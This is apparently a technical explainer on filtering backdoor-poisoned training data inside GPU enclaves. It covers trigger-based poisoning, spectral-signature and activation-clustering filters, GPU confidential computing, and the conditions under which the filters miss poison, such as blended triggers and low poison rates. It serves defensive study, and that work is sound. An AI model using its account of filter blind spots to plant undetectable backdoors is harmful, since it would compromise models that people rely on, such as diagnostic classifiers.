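# Running spectral-signature and activation-clustering poison filters inside GPU enclaves

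## Poison filters, GPU enclaves and what it means to run blind

In backdoor poisoning, an attacker adds altered examples to a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves whenever an input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger, and otherwise behaves normally. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, both published in 2018, are filters that train a model on the suspect data and look for poisoned examples in the way the model represents each one. A GPU enclave is a graphics processor, together with the virtual machine that drives it, configured so that the owner of the computer cannot read what they process. Enclaves let organisations pool data that they may not show one another. People who use poison filters normally inspect the flagged examples, but nobody is allowed to inspect them in this setting.

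In an invented example, five hospitals want to train one model to read chest X-rays. Each hospital is a contributor, a party that supplies encrypted training data the others may not see, and each sends 10,000 images to a shared GPU enclave. Of the 50,000 images, 30,000 are labeled "clear" and 20,000 "pneumonia". At one hospital, an attacker has taken 1,500 X-rays that show pneumonia, added a small bright mark (the trigger) to a corner of each, and changed their labels to "clear". "Clear" is the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered images to receive. The poison rate, ε, is 5% of the target class or 3% of the whole set. These figures are easy to mix up, so it matters which one a source means. If the attack works, anyone who can put the mark on an X-ray can hide a case of pneumonia from the model. The attack could happen without the hospital's knowledge, through a single compromised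 annotator or file server.

### How a backdoor gets in, and where it shows

*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of data poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), separates backdoors from cruder attacks that aim to lower a model's overall accuracy. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy alone, so the usual check on a held-out test set does not reveal it. The hospitals' situation is what the survey calls training from scratch, where the user controls the training but collects data from sources that an attacker may have reached.

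A small amount of poison can be enough to plant a backdoor, though the amount needed varies with the data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, added 250 mislabelled images to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The added images equalled 5% of one class and 0.5% of the whole set. The resulting models scored 92–93% on normal test images, as a cleanly trained model does, and had an attack success rate (the share of triggered test images assigned to the target class) close to 90%. Two of their attacks used a single altered pixel as the trigger, either a grey one beside an aeroplane that could pass for cloud or a brown one on a car that could pass for dirt. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, put a sticky note on images of stop signs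 and relabelled them as speed limits. They could not get that backdoor to work when poison made up 10% of the target class or less.

Both filters rely on the observation that a network processes poisoned and clean images differently, even when it gives them the same label. A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, and the list of numbers that a chosen layer produces for one example is that example's representation. The network labels a clean X-ray "clear" because it finds healthy lungs, but it gives a poisoned one the same label because it finds signs of pneumonia together with the mark. This difference appears in the representations. Tran and colleagues argue that the gap should be wide because the trigger predicts the label almost perfectly, so training rewards the network for amplifying it. Chen and colleagues point out that a backdoored model must still tell its source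 class from its target class on normal inputs, which should keep the representations of poisoned examples close to those of the class they came from.

Poison is much harder to detect in the raw images than in the model's representations of them. When Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class of handwritten digits, grouping the pixels separated poison from clean with 58.6% accuracy, while grouping the representations reached 99.97%. Tran and colleagues also tried their method on the pixels and found the signal too weak to detect. The triggers were simple, the data sets were small, and the researchers planted the triggers they were looking for, so the near-perfect numbers are best read only as proof that the effect exists.

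Spectral-signature filtering scores each example in a class by how far its representation lies from the class average along one direction, then removes the highest-scoring examples. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and tests whether one of them is poison.

### How a GPU enclave works

Methods that compute on data without decrypting it are far from practical for this job. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead of homomorphic encryption, which does arithmetic directly on encrypted numbers, at up to 10,000 times. An enclave instead decrypts the data, computes at near normal speed, and relies on hardware to keep everyone else out.

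A GPU enclave starts with a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts against the host. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. "Host" here includes the cloud company's administrators and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's design by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, explains that each confidential VM gets its own temporary key, which circuits in the processor's memory controller use to encrypt everything the VM writes to memory.

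The host then switches the GPU into confidential mode, which shuts the host out and encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU. The switch takes effect after a reset, during which the firmware wipes the GPU's memory and raises a hardware firewall. Next, the GPU and NVIDIA's driver inside the confidential VM agree on shared session keys for encrypting what they send each other. They do this with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a standard way for two parties to agree on a secret over a line that others can tap.

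Before any hospital hands over a key, it needs evidence that all this happened. Attestation provides this evidence in a hardware-signed report of the firmware and software that were loaded. Gu and colleagues describe how this works on the GPU. Each chip leaves the factory with a unique secret fused into it, and it uses that secret and the firmware measurements to derive the key that signs the report. The report holds 64 records, each containing a hash (a short fingerprint) of some component or setting. A verifier checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA has not revoked them, then compares the fingerprints with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The CPU produces a separate report on the confidential VM. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* specifies that secrets such as decryption keys enter the VM only after verification. Once the hospitals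 release their keys, the 50,000 encrypted files become readable, but only inside the VM.

The GPU still cannot reach into the VM's private memory, so data crosses by way of a bounce buffer, a staging area in shared memory which the host can see. For a batch of X-rays the steps are:

1. The confidential VM decrypts the images with the hospital's key, in its private memory.
2. The driver encrypts them again with a session key and places them in the bounce buffer.
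3. The GPU copies them out, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.

Results go back the same way. Commands also travel this way, so each kernel launch, the CPU's order to the GPU to run one function, is encrypted and signed. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a newer arrangement that encrypts the link itself and needs no bounce buffer, but it requires a Blackwell GPU and a CPU that supports it.

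### Which parts are encrypted

CPU memory and the CPU–GPU link are encrypted, but whether NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, is encrypted depends on the hardware generation. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, an eight-GPU server of the older Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives) sends NVLink traffic unencrypted even in its protected mode, while a Blackwell server encrypts it. NVIDIA gave speed as the reason when it announced the Hopper mode. If the hospitals' job needs several GPUs, the hardware generation therefore determines whether activations and gradients are encrypted as they travel between GPUs.

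NVIDIA's documents seem inconsistent about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. In a passage about denial of service, Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which a reader could fairly take to mean that GPU memory holds only encrypted data. But NVIDIA's technical introduction to the H100's confidential mode states that the compute engines work on plaintext data and that the high-bandwidth memory beside them in the chip package is not encrypted. This more specific statement should take precedence, and Gu and colleagues, who have no product to sell, agree that code and data must be in GPU memory as plaintext while the GPU works on them. The firewall protects them by blocking the host's access to the protected region. Physically tapping the memory would require opening the package, and NVIDIA excludes attacks of that sophistication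 from its threat model.

The one exception is the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which uses video memory outside the GPU. NVIDIA's release notes state that this card encrypts traffic to and from that memory. The H100 does not encrypt its video memory traffic.

Plaintext in GPU memory is convenient for a poison filter because, once the images and representations are there, the arithmetic runs as it would outside an enclave. The slowdown comes mostly from moving data between the CPU and GPU. Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4–8% throughput loss on an H100, but for language model inference rather than training.

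Some information still reaches the host. Gu and colleagues intercepted traffic between a confidential VM and an H100 and found that message contents were encrypted but the headers of some message queues were not, and that the timing of certain large transfers hinted at their size. A curious cloud administrator might learn something about when the job is busy and how much data it is moving. The researchers could not determine whether the same is true of CUDA, the NVIDIA programming layer the filters would use, because its software is closed.

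### The job in order

1. **Train the preliminary model.** The enclave trains a classifier on all 50,000 images, poison included. This model exists only to supply representations. It has to pick up the backdoor, since a model that ignored the mark would have no reason to treat the poisoned images as special.
2. **Extract representations.** Every image goes through the preliminary model once and the program keeps the output of one layer. Chen and colleagues used the last hidden layer. Tran and colleagues reported results for a layer slightly further back, because on average it led to the removal of the most poison.
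3. **Score.** The filter works through one label at a time, looking for outliers or for a suspicious group.
4. **Delete.** The removal budget is the number of examples that the filter deletes from each class. Tran and colleagues set it at 1.5 times an upper bound on the amount of poison. If the hospitals somehow guessed 1,500 correctly, that would be 2,250 images from "clear" and another 2,250 from "pneumonia", because the program does not know which class the attacker chose. Even a perfect ranking would then cost 3,000 clean images. A clean example that the filter flags is a false positive.
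5. **Retrain.** A fresh model starts from random weights on what is left, and the preliminary model goes in the bin. Chen and colleagues also tried a cheaper repair, giving the poisoned examples their true labels and continuing to train. It converged in 14 epochs (passes through the data), against 80 for training from scratch.
6. **Report.** The finished model leaves the enclave, with a count of deletions per class and the attestation report, which shows what software was loaded and not whether the filter caught the poison.

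Neither filter seems to have a published end-to-end test inside a GPU enclave. Any estimate of the resources the whole job needs therefore has to combine separate measurements of the filters on open data and the enclaves on other workloads.

### What the engineer can no longer do

The engineer who wrote the program works blind because the hospitals release their keys only to a program that they have checked and that lets no images out. Confidential mode keeps out the host, but it wouldn't stop a program inside the enclave from exporting every flagged X-ray if its author had written it to. The slowdown and the loss of human judgement therefore have different causes. Encrypted transfers would slow the job down even if the hospitals were happy to share everything, and the loss of human judgement would be just as bad on an ordinary server under the same rules.

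The biggest loss from running blind is the ability to look at the flagged images. Chen and colleagues offer automatic tests for whether a group is poison, but they also built tools for users who may want to confirm the verdict before acting on it. One shrinks all the images in a group and tiles them into a mosaic, which for the traffic signs plainly showed that stop signs with sticky notes had been labelled "speed limit". Another averages the images. For film reviews, they listed the main topics of each group. In a group of 479 supposedly negative reviews, set against 4,798 others, the word "travelerthehorse" was at the top of the list. One review in that group read "Best indie of the year, so far -travelerthehorse", which makes the poisoning clear to anyone who sees it.

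The hospitals' engineer sees only the number of flagged images, whereas Chen and colleagues could look at the images themselves. Suppose the filter flags 1,400 images labelled "clear". They might be the attacker's, but they might equally be X-rays of small children, or of healthy lungs taken on one hospital's ageing scanner, which leaves a bright artefact near the edge. A radiologist could tell within a minute. Without that check, deleting the group risks removing the patients the model most needs to learn about.

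Asking the contributor about flagged files is not much help either. With open data, an engineer would call the hospital and ask where the files came from. With an enclave, the program would first have to reveal which files it flagged, which discloses something about patients' records, and the person who answers might be the attacker.

The enclave also hides plots of the clusters. Chen and colleagues plotted the representations of a class in three dimensions, and the poisoned classes visibly split into two clusters, while an unpoisoned one did not. Such a plot has one point per patient, so the hospitals would have to decide whether they can release it. Even if they did, it would not show which points were poisoned. Published plots can colour poisoned and clean points differently because the researchers planted the poison themselves.

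The same missing knowledge makes the filter hard to tune by eye. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups whether or not it contains poison, so someone has to set a threshold for what counts as suspicious. One measure that Chen and colleagues tried, the silhouette score, rates how well a class splits in two, but two of their ten poisoned classes scored within the range of the clean ones. They suggest calibrating on trusted data, which the hospitals may not have. On a research data set, an engineer can try several settings, retrain after each and keep the one that brings down the attack success rate. In the enclave nobody knows the trigger, so nobody can make the triggered test images needed to measure that rate.

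## Training the preliminary model on data that may be poisoned

The hospitals pay to train the preliminary model and then discard it. This expense is hard to avoid because the filters detect a difference that appears only after a model has learned the trigger.

### Why the raw data is not enough

The signal in raw pixels was too weak for Tran and colleagues to find, even when they switched off data augmentation (the random flips and shifts that training programs apply to images) so that the trigger stayed in one place. Images of the same class already differ so much that a few altered pixels hardly register.

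A trained network discards much of that variety and amplifies the trigger, but the signal is still hard to find. Tran and colleagues compared 5,000 correctly labelled images with 500 poisoned ones by the length of their representations, and the two groups overlapped substantially. Comparing the representations with a random direction separated the groups no better. They separated clearly only along the direction in which the class varies most, which is the direction spectral signatures uses.

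The filter therefore has no signal to detect if the preliminary model never learns the trigger, and a weaker signal if the model only partly learns it. The table shows five of Tran and colleagues' attacks, each with 250 poisoned images, or 5% of the target class.

| Attack success rate of the preliminary model | Poisoned images missed, out of 250 | Attack success rate after deletion and retraining | Same rate for a model trained on clean data |
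|---|---|---|---|
| 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 87.8% | 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Filtering missed the most poisoned images for the two most weakly learned backdoors, though the pattern is loose. The missed images did little damage here, since even 57 of them raised the final model's attack success rate by less than a percentage point. One likely reason is that the preliminary and final models had the same design, so a trigger that the preliminary model only partly learned from 250 images would not be learned by the final model from 57.

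The hospitals shouldn't assume the retrained model is safe because the filter missed only a few poisoned images. In *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*, Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022) poisoned 1,000 CIFAR-10 images (2% of the training set) with a trigger that networks learn easily. Their filter removed all but about 32 of them, yet the attack still succeeded 68.9% of the time on the retrained model. The number of missed images is a poor measure of risk unless the hospitals also know how easy the trigger is to learn, which nobody knows in the enclave.

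The filters can fail even when the preliminary model has learned the trigger. Wang and colleagues tested both 2018 filters against a faint pattern spread across the whole image, which had an attack success rate of 99.9% on an undefended model. The rate was 97.4% after spectral signatures and 100% after activation clustering, even though the researchers had told both filters the target class. Their explanation is that a network trained on such a pattern can place poisoned images close to clean images of the target class, whereas a small patch leaves most of the source class visible. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where both filters did well against two of six attacks and poorly against the other four, though all six backdoors worked almost every time. The small bright mark in the hospital example is the kind of trigger these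 filters handle best.

### The same architecture or a smaller one

A smaller preliminary model would save money but could miss a trigger that the larger final model learns. In Tran and colleagues' experiments with 250 poisoned images, ResNet, the design behind the table above, usually learned the backdoor, while VGG, an older image network design, in many cases did not. A team that used VGG to filter and ResNet for the final model could delete mostly clean images and then train a backdoored classifier on the rest. The reverse pairing would be much safer. The preliminary model should learn triggers at least as quickly as the final model, and the simplest way to arrange that is to use the same architecture and settings for both.

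It is less clear how small the preliminary model can be. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, trained a small network (WRN16-1) and a larger one (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 under six attacks. With no defence, the attack success rate averaged 99.5% on the small network and 100% on the large one, so the small network's limited capacity did not stop it from learning the backdoors. But in five of the six attacks, poison made up 10% of the training set, over three times the hospitals' 3%, and a small network might learn a backdoor less reliably with less poison.

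Network size had a much larger effect on some detectors. D-ST, an existing method that tries to recognise clean examples, caught on average 39% of the poison with the small network and 85% with the large one. Zhao and Wressnegger think the small network never fully learned the ordinary task. Their own method, HARVEY, trains a model to recognise poison instead and caught 99.7% with either network. The comparison did not include spectral signatures or activation clustering. Both need the trigger to stand out against fairly compact clean classes, so network size probably affects them more than HARVEY but less than D-ST, and a small preliminary model that recognises pneumonia poorly would not be worth the compute it saves.

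### Layer, epochs, augmentation and seed

Tran and colleagues chose the second-to-last block of their ResNet, which worked best on average, though many other late layers also worked. On handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues detected more poison with the last hidden layer alone than with earlier layers added, and they suggest that early layers respond to low-level features that only add noise. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) describes a finding by Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li that poisoned and clean examples differ most at one crucial layer. If that layer changes from one network to another, a fixed rule such as "use the last hidden layer" will sometimes miss the best one. With open data, an engineer would plant some poison, try every layer and keep the best one. The hospitals' engineer can do the same on public X-rays before the job starts,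 then write the chosen layer into the program.

Models usually learn backdoors early in training. Li and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks, with 10% of the whole set poisoned, and plotted the loss (a measure of how wrong or hesitant the model's predictions are) separately for clean and poisoned images. The loss on poisoned images fell much faster in every case. For six of the attacks, it was almost zero after two epochs. The other three took longer, and the loss fell more slowly when less of the data was poisoned, so two epochs would be a risky choice for the hospitals.

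A preliminary model trained long enough to reach decent accuracy on ordinary X-rays has probably learned an easy trigger. It is unclear whether the filters would work as well on a model stopped at that point, because the loss curves show when the model learns the poisoned images' labels, not how far their representations have moved from the clean ones. Stopping early also brings back the mismatch problem, since the final model will train for longer and have more time to learn a slow trigger. The cautious choice is to train the preliminary model for the full schedule.

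Contrary to the usual advice, it makes sense to turn augmentation off, or down, for the preliminary run only. Li and colleagues switched it off when they planted their backdoors because it weakens them. In the hospitals' data, for example, a random crop can cut off the corner of an X-ray and the bright mark with it, leaving a pneumonia image labelled "clear" with nothing to explain the label. That weakening is welcome in the final model, but in the preliminary model it hides the signal the filter relies on. With less or no augmentation, the preliminary classifier will generalise less well, and more clean images may stand out as unusual. I expect turning it down to be worthwhile for small patches, though Li and colleagues' remark concerns the strength of the backdoor, not the number of poisoned images a filter then catches.

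The effect of the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, is harder to judge. Tran and colleagues repeated their experiments with different random triggers, so the variation they report comes from the attack. Among attacks that added 250 images to the "bird" class, the filter missed between 0 and 57 of them. The hospitals could train two or three preliminary models with different seeds and check whether the filter flags the same images each time. Agreement would rule out an accident of one run, but it wouldn't prove that the images are poisoned, because an unusual scanner would also produce the same outliers every time.

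### Ready-made and label-free encoders

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a representation. If someone else has already trained a good one, the hospitals could skip the preliminary run, pass their images through that encoder and apply the filter to the output. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) seem at first to show that this works. They looked for poison in the representations of CLIP, a kind of model trained on image-caption pairs, and report cleaning a web data set of about three million pairs in 15 minutes on four NVIDIA A100 GPUs.

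The 15 minutes covers only the scoring. Huang and colleagues first trained CLIP on the suspect data, which took about 100 GPU-hours, compared with one GPU-hour for the search. Their encoder had therefore seen the poison, so the result provides little evidence about how the search would perform with an encoder that had not.

Their method compares each image with a random batch of others and checks whether unusually few of them are similar to it. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, the best variants scored a poisoned image higher than a clean one at least 97% of the time for every attack. Even at 98%, some 46,000 clean pairs among the 2.3 million downloaded would outrank the average poisoned one. The remedy was to delete the top-scoring 10% of the data, which brought most attack success rates below 1% and barely changed ordinary accuracy. Five hospitals' labelled X-rays probably contain less junk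 than web data, so deleting 10% of them could lose more useful examples.

Detection was also usually a little worse with a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) than with ResNet-50, and Huang and colleagues suggest filtering with ResNet-50 and then training whichever encoder is wanted. The gap was largest for clean-label poison, where the attacker adds the trigger to images already in the target class and leaves their labels or captions unchanged. The detection score was about 97% with ResNet-50 and about 70% with the transformer, but the transformer had hardly learned that backdoor, with an attack success rate of 19% against 95% for ResNet-50.

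An encoder that was not trained on the hospitals' data has not learned from it to treat the bright mark as important. It would probably place a poisoned X-ray among other X-rays of pneumonia, if it can recognise pneumonia at all. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) indirectly supports this.

The study trained networks on the same poisoned images with and without labels. Training with labels gathered the poisoned images into their own cluster, even under a clean-label attack, while training without labels left them near images of their true class.

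Wang and colleagues trained an encoder on the suspect images without labels for 1,000 epochs, then deleted every image whose label differed from the majority of its neighbours. This removed about 97% of the poison and 11% of the clean images. At that rate the hospitals would lose about 5,300 clean X-rays, and borderline cases, on which radiologists disagree, would be the most likely to be deleted. Training for 1,000 epochs also means the method saves no compute. It would probably miss clean-label poison, because its labels are correct.

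The choice of encoder greatly affects the damage. When Wang and colleagues substituted an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild its input, the filter kept only 22% of the clean images and the final model's accuracy fell to 51%. The hospitals also cannot assume that the 2018 filters will work on label-free representations. *DEFUSE* (2026) notes that detectors designed for supervised models have proved ineffective on self-supervised ones, which are trained without labels, and that recent work gets around this by first clustering the data into invented classes.

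### Early training loss

Li and colleagues rejected a filter based on the early drop in loss, which would train for a few epochs and then delete the examples the model has learned best. It would take much less compute, but their curves show averages, and some poisoned images keep a high loss. Some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so the few that the filter misses may be enough. Training for longer does not help, because after about 20 epochs many clean images also have a low loss.

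Their alternative pushes an example's loss back up whenever it drops below 0.5, but the model learns poisoned images so quickly that their loss tends to stay low anyway. After 20 of 100 epochs, the program sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and spends the rest of the run making the model unlearn them. This reduced the average attack success rate across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%. It was less effective against triggers blended into the whole image, which still succeeded 16% of the time.

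HARVEY goes further and trains a better detector on the poison itself. After a first run of 20 epochs, it takes the half of the data with the lowest loss, in which poison is over-represented, and trains a new model to learn that half and unlearn the other. It then uses the new model to split the data again and repeats the process. After about ten rounds, the model has learned the backdoor well and little else. Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY detected at least 98.5% of the poison in every test, although about a third of the images it discarded on CIFAR-10 were clean. The procedure took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training.

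Any filter that relies on early loss will miss poison that the model learns slowly. Li and colleagues found that some attacks designed to make poisoned images resemble the target class in the model's internal representations slow the drop in loss on those images. *BackdoorBench* (2024) also reports cases with BadNets, the standard small-patch attack, in which the loss on poisoned images was no lower than on clean ones. In the hospitals' data, the filter is also likely to flag clean images, since very ordinary healthy lungs are easy to learn and would have a low loss too.

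### Fine-tuning an existing model

Fine-tuning a pretrained base model on the hospitals' data would shorten the preliminary run. If the program updates only the final layer, the representations never change, and the filter misses the same poison it would miss with a ready-made encoder. If it updates every layer, the model can learn the trigger, but a short run with small updates may learn it only weakly. The filter would then miss poison whose trigger a final model trained from scratch would learn. This risk shrinks if the final model starts from the same base and follows the same schedule. Many medical classifiers are already trained this way.

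A base model can also come with its own backdoor. Huang and colleagues found that 798 near-identical birthday-cake pictures with the same caption had accidentally created a backdoor trigger in a widely used public CLIP model. A pattern they recovered from that model worked on 98.9% of test images. Such a backdoor would do less harm in a preliminary model than in a final one, but it could distort the representations that the filter depends on.

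### What changes inside the enclave

The preliminary model is a working backdoored classifier, by design in HARVEY's case. It has also trained on every hospital's records, and a trained network can retain details of individual examples. For both reasons, the program has to destroy the model inside the enclave, along with the saved representations and any intermediate copies of the weights. Keeping everything in the confidential VM's memory makes this easier, because the key that encrypts the memory is temporary. If a long run needs to save its progress to disk, the program should encrypt those files with a key that exists only inside the VM.

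Debugging is also harder when nobody can see the data. Huang and colleagues looked at their top-scoring images and found that many were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available". They found the birthday cakes the same way. Inside an enclave, the program would have deleted both without anyone learning why. If the hospitals' preliminary run goes wrong, perhaps because one hospital stores its X-rays with black and white reversed, the engineer can't open a few files to find the cause. The engineer can instead rehearse the whole job on public X-rays and have the program check formats, brightness ranges and duplicates automatically. The hospitals can also agree in advance on a few numbers that may leave the enclave, such as the training loss and the accuracy for each class.

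Those numbers will not show the most important failure, a preliminary model that never learned the trigger. A backdoor does not change ordinary accuracy, so this model looks the same as one that did learn it. If the filter then finds nothing, the data may be clean or the preliminary model may be bad. One possible check is for the program to plant its own trigger in a few hundred images and count how many the filter recovers. This would detect a run that cannot learn backdoors at all, but it would be weaker evidence about the attacker's trigger, which may be easier or harder to learn. The filter could also flag the planted images and miss the attacker's, so the test would need a separate training run, at additional cost.

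## Spectral signatures: scoring examples along one direction

Once the preliminary model has learned the trigger, the program inside the enclave holds a representation of every X-ray, often thousands of numbers long. Spectral signatures scores each representation along the direction in which its class varies most. This works when the poison causes that variation, but if something else causes more variation than the poison, the filter deletes clean images and keeps the poisoned ones.

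### The algorithm

Tran and colleagues start with the training set, an untrained network and an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. The program trains the network on everything, then does the following for each class:

1. Average the representations of the n examples in the class.
2. Subtract that average from every representation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M. If each representation has d numbers, M has n rows and d columns.
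3. Find v, the top right singular vector of M. This is the direction, written as a vector of length one, that gives the largest total when the program projects every row onto it, squares the results and adds them up. The square root of that total is the first singular value.
4. Score each example as τ = ((r − r̄) · v)², where r is its representation and r̄ is the class average.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, as many as 1.5 times the bound.

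After filtering the last class, the program retrains the network from a new random initialization on the remaining examples. The printed algorithm uses ε for the upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, but the paper's theory uses ε for a fraction. If ε is the fraction of a class that is poisoned, the removal budget is 1.5 × ε × n, where n is the number of examples in the class. A wrong bound discards clean data unnecessarily or leaves poisoned examples in the training set.

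None of these steps needs a person to look at an image, and the scoring takes little compute because the program never has to decompose M completely. It can start from any direction, multiply by M and then by M's transpose, rescale the result to length one, and repeat until the direction settles. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) tested the filter on models of source code and compared the results from different singular vectors.

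### Ten X-rays by hand

Suppose a class contains ten X-rays labelled "clear", and the network represents each with only two numbers. Images A to H are clean, and P and Q are poisoned.

| Image | Representation | Minus the class average | Projection on v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.4, −0.8) | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| B | (−1, 0) | (−1.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | 2.56 |
| C | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.2) | −0.2 | 0.04 |
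| D | (0, −1) | (−0.6, −1.8) | −1.8 | 3.24 |
| E | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| F | (−1, −1) | (−1.6, −1.8) | −2.4 | 5.76 |
| G | (1, −1) | (0.4, −1.8) | −1.2 | 1.44 |
| H | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0.2) | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| P | (2.4, 3.2) | (1.8, 2.4) | 3.0 | 9.00 |
| Q | (3.6, 4.8) | (3.0, 4.0) | 5.0 | 25.00 |

The class average is (0.6, 0.8). The third column is the matrix M, and MᵀM is a two-by-two matrix with rows (21.12, 20.16) and (20.16, 32.88). v is the direction that this matrix stretches most without turning. Here v is (0.6, 0.8), which the matrix sends to (28.8, 38.4), 48 times as long. The scores in the last column also add up to 48, so the first singular value is √48, or about 6.9. For the eight clean images alone, it would be about 2.4.

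If the bound is two poisoned images, the budget is three, and the program deletes Q, P and F. Image F is a false positive. It is far from the average on the opposite side from the poison, but it still scores highly because squaring removes the sign.

Suppose the eight clean patients also vary widely in something unrelated to the mark, such as body size, and that this variation is at right angles to v. If the clean points are stretched threefold in that direction and the poisoned points stay where they are, the sum of squares there rises from 6 to 54, which exceeds the 48 along v. The top singular vector therefore rotates by 90 degrees. P and Q now project to zero, the lowest possible score, so the program deletes three healthy X-rays and keeps both poisoned ones.

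### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove that the filter works if the clean and poisoned groups are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned fraction of the class, and let σ be an upper bound on the standard deviation of either group in any direction. If the squared distance between the two group averages is at least 6σ²/ε, there is a threshold along v such that fewer than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond it and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie within it.

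The proof first shows that v must point roughly from one group to the other. Write Δ for the difference between the averages. The variance of the mixed class along any direction has two parts: the spread inside each group, which is at most σ², and a part that exists only because the groups have different centres. Along Δ itself the second part is ε(1 − ε)|Δ|². Since v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along v is at least that large, and the spread inside the groups can supply no more than σ² of it. The rest must come from the gap, so:

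ε(1 − ε)(v · Δ)² ≥ ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² − σ²

With |Δ|² at 6σ²/ε or more, (v · Δ)² is at least two-thirds of |Δ|², and therefore at least 4σ²/ε. (The paper states this step with 2σ²/ε, but its own proof reaches 4σ²/ε, and the conclusion needs the larger figure.)

By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/k² of any group lies more than k standard deviations from the group's average. With a 5% poison rate and the smallest distance between the clean and poisoned averages that the lemma allows, 11σ, the two averages are at least 9.9σ apart along v. At 9.9σ, the average of the whole class is about 0.5σ from the clean average and 9.4σ from the poisoned one, and the threshold is about 5σ from the class average. A clean example must be almost 4.5σ from the clean average to cross the threshold, and a poisoned example must be almost 4.5σ from the poisoned average, in the other direction, to escape. At most about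 5% of either group can be that far from its average.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are rough. At a 10% rate, the same steps would let up to 17% of the poison fall below the threshold, more than the 10% stated in the lemma.

The required distance grows as the poison becomes rarer, because a few examples add too little variance to turn v towards them. It is about 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned and about 24σ at 1%. Low rates are a realistic concern, since *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that all its attacks on code models succeeded every time even at a 1% poison rate, apparently measured over the whole training set.

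The version of the lemma for a finite data set replaces the 6 with a 10, which raises the required distance at 5% to 14σ. It also needs on the order of d log n/ε examples. If the hospitals' network produced 4,096 numbers per image, that would be about 840,000 "clear" X-rays, ignoring an unspecified constant, but the hospitals have 30,000.

These requirements are sufficient but not necessary. Chebyshev's inequality holds for data of any shape, so it guarantees only that at most 5% of examples lie more than about 4.5σ from the average. In bell-shaped data, about 5% lie more than 2σ away. For the ten X-rays, the poison rate is 20% and σ is 1, so the lemma requires the clean and poisoned averages to be at least 5.5 apart. They are 5 apart, but the two poisoned images still get the highest scores.

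Real networks can miss the lemma's condition by more. In Tran and colleagues' experiment with cars mislabelled as cats, the poison moved the class average by 7.34. If 500 of the 5,500 images were poisoned, which fits the reported singular values much better than 250 would, the clean and poisoned averages were about 81 apart. The clean cats' standard deviation along their widest direction, σ, was about 14.4, so the distance was 5.6σ, while the lemma requires 8.1σ. Yet in every ResNet run that targeted cats with 500 images, at most four poisoned images survived the filter. An engineer who found that the hospitals' data didn't meet the lemma's condition would therefore learn very little about whether the filter works on that data.

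### The 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues first tested spectral signatures on a 32-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They chose eight pairs of source and target classes, four by hand and four at random. For each pair they generated triggers with a random shape (a single pixel, an X or an L), position and colour, then added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to the target class. They measured attack success on 1,000 triggered test images, filtered the training set once, retrained and measured again.

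They also recorded what the poison did to the singular values for two of the attacks.

| Images in the class | First singular value | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats only | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and mislabelled cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |
| Birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and mislabelled planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |

No direction stands out much among the clean cats. Adding the cars almost doubles the first singular value and barely changes the other two, so nearly all the new variance lies along one direction. The effect is weaker for the birds. The hospitals would never see a "clean" row for their own data, but they could compare the first singular value with the second. Releasing a few such numbers per class would reveal little about any patient. Unusual healthy patients could also produce a large gap between the two values.

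The full results cover 18 triggers, each at two doses. With 250 poisoned images, or 5% of the clean class, the attack success rate before filtering ranged from 74% to almost 100%. One pass of the filter left 116 of the 4,500 poisoned images across the 18 runs, and half of the runs had none left. With 500 poisoned images, the attack success rate before filtering was at least 90%, and the filter left only 19 of 9,000. The filter removed a larger share of the poison at the higher dose, as the lemma predicts.

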